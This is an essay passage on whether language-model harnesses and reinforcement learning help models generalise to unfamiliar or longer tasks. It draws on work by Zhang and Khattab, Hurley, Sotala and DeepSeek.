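Alex Zhang and his supervisor Omar Khattab, at MIT, propose a different remedy for unfamiliar tasks. In a July 2026 post, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, they argue that a harness can break a new task into calls that each look familiar to the model. Zhang told Scientific American that a model that can do each of two tasks does worse when it has to do both at once.

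A recursive language model is a harness that stores the user's prompt as a variable in a coding environment, like a file on disk, according to MIT CSAIL. The main model writes a program that divides the text into pieces, sends each piece to another copy of the model, and combines the answers.

The main model can count the spam in 10,000 messages without reading any of them. It checks how many messages there are, writes a loop that sends small batches to other copies of itself, and adds up the results. Counting the geography questions in a long list takes almost the same program, so a strategy the main model learns on one task can work on the other.

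Zhang and Khattab describe calls that resemble the model's training data as "locally in-distribution". In *RLM Code*, shashikant86, who developed a similar system, points out that no harness can guarantee that calls will be familiar in this way. Even a short, simple call may be unfamiliar, depending on what the model saw in training.

The main evidence concerns long inputs. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Zhang and Khattab found that models trained on short inputs still worked on inputs 8 to 32 times longer. Ben Burtenshaw reproduced this kind of transfer with Qwen3-4B, which he trained on 32,000-token inputs from TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type. The skill carried over to 256,000-token TREC inputs and to a spam task with 128,000-token inputs.

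These tasks suit the method very well because the model can judge each item separately and then combine the results. Errors still compound, so at 99% accuracy per call, 32 independent calls are all correct only 72% of the time.

Other tasks don't divide this neatly, although they appear to. Hurley gives the example of emails split into two batches. Alice and Bob wrote the emails in the first batch, and Alice, Bob and Carol wrote those in the second. A model can count the emails that contain a link by adding the totals for each batch. If it counts senders the same way, it counts Alice and Bob twice and gets five instead of three.

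Hurley tested whether a model trained for the harness would wrongly add up the senders, counting some people twice. On 13 pairs of tasks, the trained model lost 8 points more on senders than on links, relative to the untrained model. With only the random seed changed, the difference was 46 points. But both models counted people twice equally often, in two of 13 cases with one seed and one of 13 with the other. The test therefore neither confirms nor rules out harmful transfer.

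Reinforcement learning inside a harness can also teach a strategy that doesn't generalise. As shashikant86 explains, a model can solve short tasks by passing the whole problem to a single copy of itself, but this fails once the input is too long. A hint to divide the work may prevent this, but too much guidance can hurt performance. According to *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better*, a harness can split a task too finely, and one that specifies only the initial steps can outperform one that specifies them all.

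A harness can therefore complement reinforcement learning. It reduces the variety of situations the model has to handle, but the model still has to learn how to divide the work, and training can help with that. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), Zhang predicts that the boundary between model and harness will disappear, and that the language models people use in the near future will be what researchers now call scaffolds.

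### What later success would prove

Kaj Sotala doubts that fixing individual failures brings models any closer to general ability. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he describes simple tasks that models from 2024 and early 2025 failed. In a sliding puzzle, several models made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 presented a 30-move solution as the shortest, though a solver had found a 15-move one.

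Sotala had no doubt that developers could train models to do these tasks, so he wrote that success by later models "will not update my position at all". It mattered to him that all the models' earlier training had not been enough for such simple problems. He doubted that models with this weakness could deal with real novelty.

Sotala's argument is sound for his own examples, because developers can train on any failure once it is public. It doesn't extend to tasks that developers could not have trained on. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 and the recent proofs of open conjectures are much better tests, and models have done well on both. Sotala could reply that developers may have trained on similar games, and that reinforcement learning has its most reliable checks in mathematics.

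Thane Ruthenis, whom Sotala quotes, suggests how models might improve without becoming general. In this explanation, a model finds the "closest-match template" among problems it already knows and fills in the details. More training adds templates, so more tasks are close to one. This could explain many of the gains, including those from synthetic tools. But the explanation becomes circular, as the label "out of distribution" can be, unless its supporters say in advance which tasks have no suitable template.

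One of Sotala's own results suggests that a model can also fail because it doesn't use a method it already knows. He asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, and it named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the same puzzle again, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. Sun and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-R1. As matrix problems got harder, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and it guessed more, even though its calculations were usually right.

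Reinforcement learning could plausibly correct this kind of failure across many tasks, because the decision to calculate instead of guessing is much the same in each. Or it might correct the failure only on puzzles and matrices. Hu and colleagues think the benefits are "largely limited to the domains represented in the post-training data", while DeepSeek says its model has a "capacity to generalize its reasoning strategies to out-of-domain agentic scenarios".

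DeepSeek's strongest reply to Hu and colleagues is that it trained at a larger scale. It spent the equivalent of more than 10% of its pretraining cost on reinforcement learning, while Hu and colleagues' controlled runs each used 40,000 problems and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues can answer that in their data, the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened with longer training and larger models. Neither argument settles how far the gains spread, because the gap can widen while scores on both trained and untrained subjects rise.

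Silver and Sutton argue that an agent should keep learning in whatever environment it meets, which would make it less important for skills to transfer to tasks the agent hasn't practiced. The agent would still need a reliable signal of success in each new environment.

A more direct test would be to hold out whole types of task before training, then increase the number of training environments and track scores on the held-out tasks. If reinforcement learning mostly adds regions to the training distribution, those scores should rise only when the new environments resemble the held-out tasks. If it teaches general methods, the scores should rise even when the new environments are very different from those tasks.
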